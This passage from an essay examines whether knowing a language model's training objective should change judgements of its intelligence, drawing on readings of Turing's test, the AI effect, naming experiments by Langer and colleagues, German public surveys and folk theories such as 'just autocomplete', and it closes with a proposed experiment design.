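The word "average" excludes interrogators who are experts on machines. The computer appears intelligent if it fools the interrogator at least as often as a man pretending to be a woman does in a similar game. The criterion doesn't require a machine to pass to be intelligent, so the constant model's failure doesn't by itself show that it lacks intelligence. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's giant table of replies, which nobody could build. They presumably also exclude the chance file, since a random number generator will never produce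 the text model's weights.

The training objective is not directly part of this criterion. A chatbot that passes counts as intelligent whatever its developers trained it to do, and an interrogator who knows a lot about its training may be disqualified from judging.

Other philosophers read Turing's use of "emotional" differently. Peter Millican thinks he was warning us against emotional judgements, and Bernardo Gonçalves thinks he had in mind the prejudice that machines could never think. Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word in three ways, only the first of which implies prejudice: for objections that no argument could shift, for the "pleasure" and "pain" signals that trained one of his proposed machines, and for the concept of intelligence.

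She also argues that the game reduces bias. It hides the machine, so interrogators can't judge it by its appearance. They question the person and the machine in parallel, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should help both about equally. In the early Loebner contests, which were based on Turing's test, interrogators were so afraid of being fooled that they preferred to risk mistaking a person for a machine than the reverse.

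Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing's view was response-dependent but objects to Proudfoot's version of it. Turing seems to have thought that an expert is mistaken if she denies a machine's intelligence because she understands its program. Wheeler argues that on Proudfoot's version she is wrong only because she disagrees with people who know less. He also sees a risk of circularity, because this account explains intelligence by appeal to an interrogator's judgement, which already takes intelligence. An account of red that appeals to how things look doesn't have this problem.

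Wheeler's first objection seems a good one, because the expert can read the same conversation as everyone else and knows more besides. Proudfoot could compare the expert to someone looking at a painting through a microscope, who is badly placed to judge its colours. But a microscope hides the colours of the whole painting, while an expert who knows the program can still see everything the machine does.

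His alternative treats intelligence more like water. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, then discovered that it was H₂O, and its chemistry now determines what counts as water. Similarly, for him, an interrogator's response gives us a provisional reason to call a machine intelligent, but the final test is whether it carries out the right kind of computation. If we looked inside and found that it didn't, we could stop calling it intelligent.

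*Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'* points out that Turing also gave weight to the properties of the object itself. This fits Wheeler's view well, although the paper uses the point to defend the idea that intelligence can be both response-dependent and real. On Wheeler's view, someone still has to work out which computations count. Until then, a system's objective might be useful evidence about its computations, but two files with identical weights would have to get the same verdict whatever their training objectives were.

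### Being taken as intelligent

Rapaport (2026) takes a more practical view, that it hardly matters whether the interrogator is right. *Has AI Succeeded?* allows that language models may not be intelligent, but argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to have it. People who accept the AI-written answer at the top of a Google search treat the system like a well-informed person, even if they never ask whether it is intelligent. Believing such answers without checking them raises social and moral problems whether or not the system is intelligent.

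This is right about many of the consequences. If a patient follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, the harm doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. But, as in the experiment on population questions, people's impression of a system's intelligence can be a poor guide to whether they should believe it, so someone still has to find out what the system can do.

Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. Credulous judges have an ordinary conversation with a system and don't notice or don't care about any difference from a person. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for weaknesses and find them. These experts ask harder questions than the public, so they see different behaviour. They also know how developers built the system, so they may interpret the same behaviour differently. Only the second difference is psychological dependence. To measure it, researchers would have to show experts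 and non-experts the same conversation, and even then the groups would differ in more than their knowledge of training.

### When a solved task stops counting

In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing predicted how people would react to a successful machine. They would admit that it could do the task, but say that its method was "really rather base" and refuse to call it thinking. He said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as donkey work. He added that one might then be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't yet understand.

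People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is now called the AI effect. In the 1940s people regarded chess as a model of intellectual activity, but hardly anyone today takes winning at chess as a sign that a program can think.

The AI effect can be a reasonable response to evidence. When chess programs turned out to have no general intelligence, people learned that chess was a worse test of it than they had thought, so they were right to change their minds. The effect looks more like prejudice if people dismiss a task simply because a machine has done it, without learning anything about the method. One sign of prejudice would be that they still admire a person for doing the same task in the same way.

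In 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin gave the name "AI Effect" to something slightly different. From a list of 20 human traits, people thought AI shared some to a fair degree, such as using logic or language, but saw others, such as personality and morality, as distinctively human. According to Stanford's business school, the main test had about 800 people, half of whom read an article about an "artificial intelligence revolution" and half one about the remarkable abilities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

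So news about machines can change what people think is special about themselves. This makes the older AI effect more plausible, but doesn't test it directly. Participants rated what is essential to being human, and someone could decide that morality matters more to that without thinking that logic takes less intelligence. The article was also about what AI can do, and one about how developers train it might have had a different effect.

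The effect may not last, either. A post from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology raises the question of whether people will get used to AI's advances and stop feeling a need to rethink what it means to be human. The answer could be different for someone who has used a chatbot every day for years.

### Changing only the name

Researchers can also study the effect of background knowledge by changing how they describe a system. Newspapers and researchers may call the same software an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of term affects people's judgements.

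In the first study, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten names, with no other information, and rated whatever it referred to. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings the names explained.

| What people rated | Variation explained by the name |
|---|---|
| How familiar it was | 44% |
| How easily they could picture it | 36% |
| How competent it was | 18% |
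| How controllable it was | 14% |
| How human-like it was | 14% |
| How complex it was | 11% |

"Artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like than most of the other names, and more complex than "computer" or "automated system". It scored high for competence, as did "computer" and "computer program". "Machine learning" and "algorithm" scored lower for competence than "artificial intelligence", so a name that suggests learning gave no obvious advantage over one that suggests ordinary programming.

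The same people judged whether the system or a human would be better at 13 tasks. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgements. On a five-point scale, the average estimates for the ten names differed by at most 0.2 points, while those for the tasks differed by more than 1.8 points, from diagnosing mental illness (where people favoured humans most) to predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every name as simply "not a human".

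The second study used the names in two stories about decisions at work. Each of 622 people read one story, in which either a human manager or one of six kinds of system made the decision alone. In one story, the decision-maker sent an employee called Chris to check a machine part. In the other, the decision-maker evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Only the name of the decision-maker changed within each story.

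Overall, people considered the decision fairer when the story said "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" than when it said "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two and "robot" more. But the effects depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work. The names made no difference to people's answers on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

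The name researchers use for a system could change a study's conclusion. When the task was assigning work, people trusted a "computer program" about as much as a human manager, but they trusted an "algorithm" significantly less.

Langer and colleagues assigned the names at random, so the names caused these effects. But competence, fairness and trust aren't the same as intelligence, and people can learn little about a training objective from a name. Nobody saw a system produce anything, so people had little except the name to go on. The effect might shrink once people have used the system for an hour, or it might affect how they judge everything the system does in that time.

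Related experiments change who readers are told wrote a text. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) describes an earlier study in which readers found an AI author and a human author equally credible and trustworthy, but thought the AI author was less intelligent. This resembles the case of readers who admire an essay until they hear that a text predictor wrote it. However, readers who are told that the author is an AI learn both that it isn't a person and that someone built it in a certain way, and either could explain why they thought it less intelligent.

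People also care about whose interests a system serves. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies, which found that people see systems as warmer when their interests align with human ones, and as more competent when they operate independently of human oversight. If the same holds for training objectives, hearing that developers trained a chatbot to be helpful might make it seem kinder without making it seem cleverer. But we can't conclude this from these studies, because the interests a system pursues can differ from its training objective, as the paperclip machine shows.

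### What people believe about training

Telling people a system's objective can change their judgement only if they didn't already know it, or hadn't thought about it. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle surveyed 1,028 people in Germany in 2022 and another 1,013 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They chose both samples to represent the adult population by age, gender and education.

People in the second survey rated how likely it was that an AI writes text by calculating the most probable next word. They rated this about as likely as most of the other explanations offered, such as that the AI reassembles existing words and texts. Many answered "perhaps" to all of them. In a test with 15 statements about automatic writing, 120 people got none right and only two got as many as 14. Many thought that language models had learned to understand language as a human does.

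So in 2023 most people in Germany had no firm belief about the training objective that could influence their judgement. They have had much more contact with chatbots since then, so the figures may well be out of date.

It isn't clear that knowing more about AI makes people think less of it. In the German surveys, people who said they knew more about AI were more positive about it. Langer and colleagues found that people with a greater affinity for technology thought the systems were less complex and less human-like, but more competent. Turing's remark would explain why they saw the systems as less complex and less human-like. The higher ratings for competence suggest that people can respect a machine more even as they find it less mysterious. Both findings are correlations, though, and people can enjoy technology without understanding it.

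People who do have a view often express it in a slogan, such as "just autocomplete". Lin (2026) calls these slogans folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. Researchers can hold folk theories too, alongside their technical knowledge. Lin's article is an analysis, not an experiment.

Lin argues that several of these slogans began as careful, narrower points. "Stochastic parrots", for example, came from a broad critique of very large language models that also covered the sources of their data and the harm their text could do. The writer who called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG" of the web was making an analogy with compression. The phrases became folk theories when people used them as complete accounts of what the systems are. Lin finds the opposite mistake in phrases such as "proto-minds", which take a model's fluent and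 flexible behaviour as a sign that it resembles a person.

Lin finds traces of both views in official documents. Two academic publishers tell their authors that language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this treats these abilities as all or nothing. He would prefer policies based on which tasks a particular system can do, and how reliably.

A slogan could plausibly make people underrate a system, but people may also adopt a slogan because it fits what they already think. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot make a silly mistake may start calling it autocomplete. Lin's article can show that an inference from the slogan is bad, but it would take an experiment to show that the slogan changed anyone's mind.

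### How to test the objective itself

To test this effect directly, researchers could show all participants the same answers and vary only the description of the training objective. They could do this without lying, because developers have trained most current chatbots both to predict text and to solve problems that a program can check. They would tell one group about the first objective and another group about the second.

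Researchers should also ask participants how intelligent the system is and how many of the next 20 problems it will solve. Suppose the group told about text prediction rates the system's intelligence at 45 out of 100 on average and the other group rates it at 60, but both expect it to solve 14 problems. The description has then changed how intelligent people say the system is, but not how well they expect it to perform. They may be treating the objective as part of what makes something intelligent, as constitutive dependence says. If the first group also expects fewer correct answers, they may instead be treating the objective as evidence of the system's ability, which can be reasonable.

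The wording would need care, because "it was trained only to predict the next word" sounds more dismissive than "it was trained to solve difficult problems". A third group could hear about text prediction and also learn that language models predict text better than people do. If this group gave much higher ratings than the first group, people in the first group had probably assumed that an objective that can be stated briefly must be easy to satisfy.

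A trivial objective would be harder to test this way. Nobody should believe that training a network only to print "A" taught it to write good essays, so researchers can't pair that objective with impressive behaviour. They could instead show two groups a network that prints "A" over and over, telling one group that engineers had trained it from scratch to do this and the other that they had first trained it on a library of text. If the second group called the network more intelligent, they wouldn't necessarily be mistaken, because the network might retain some of what it learned from the library.
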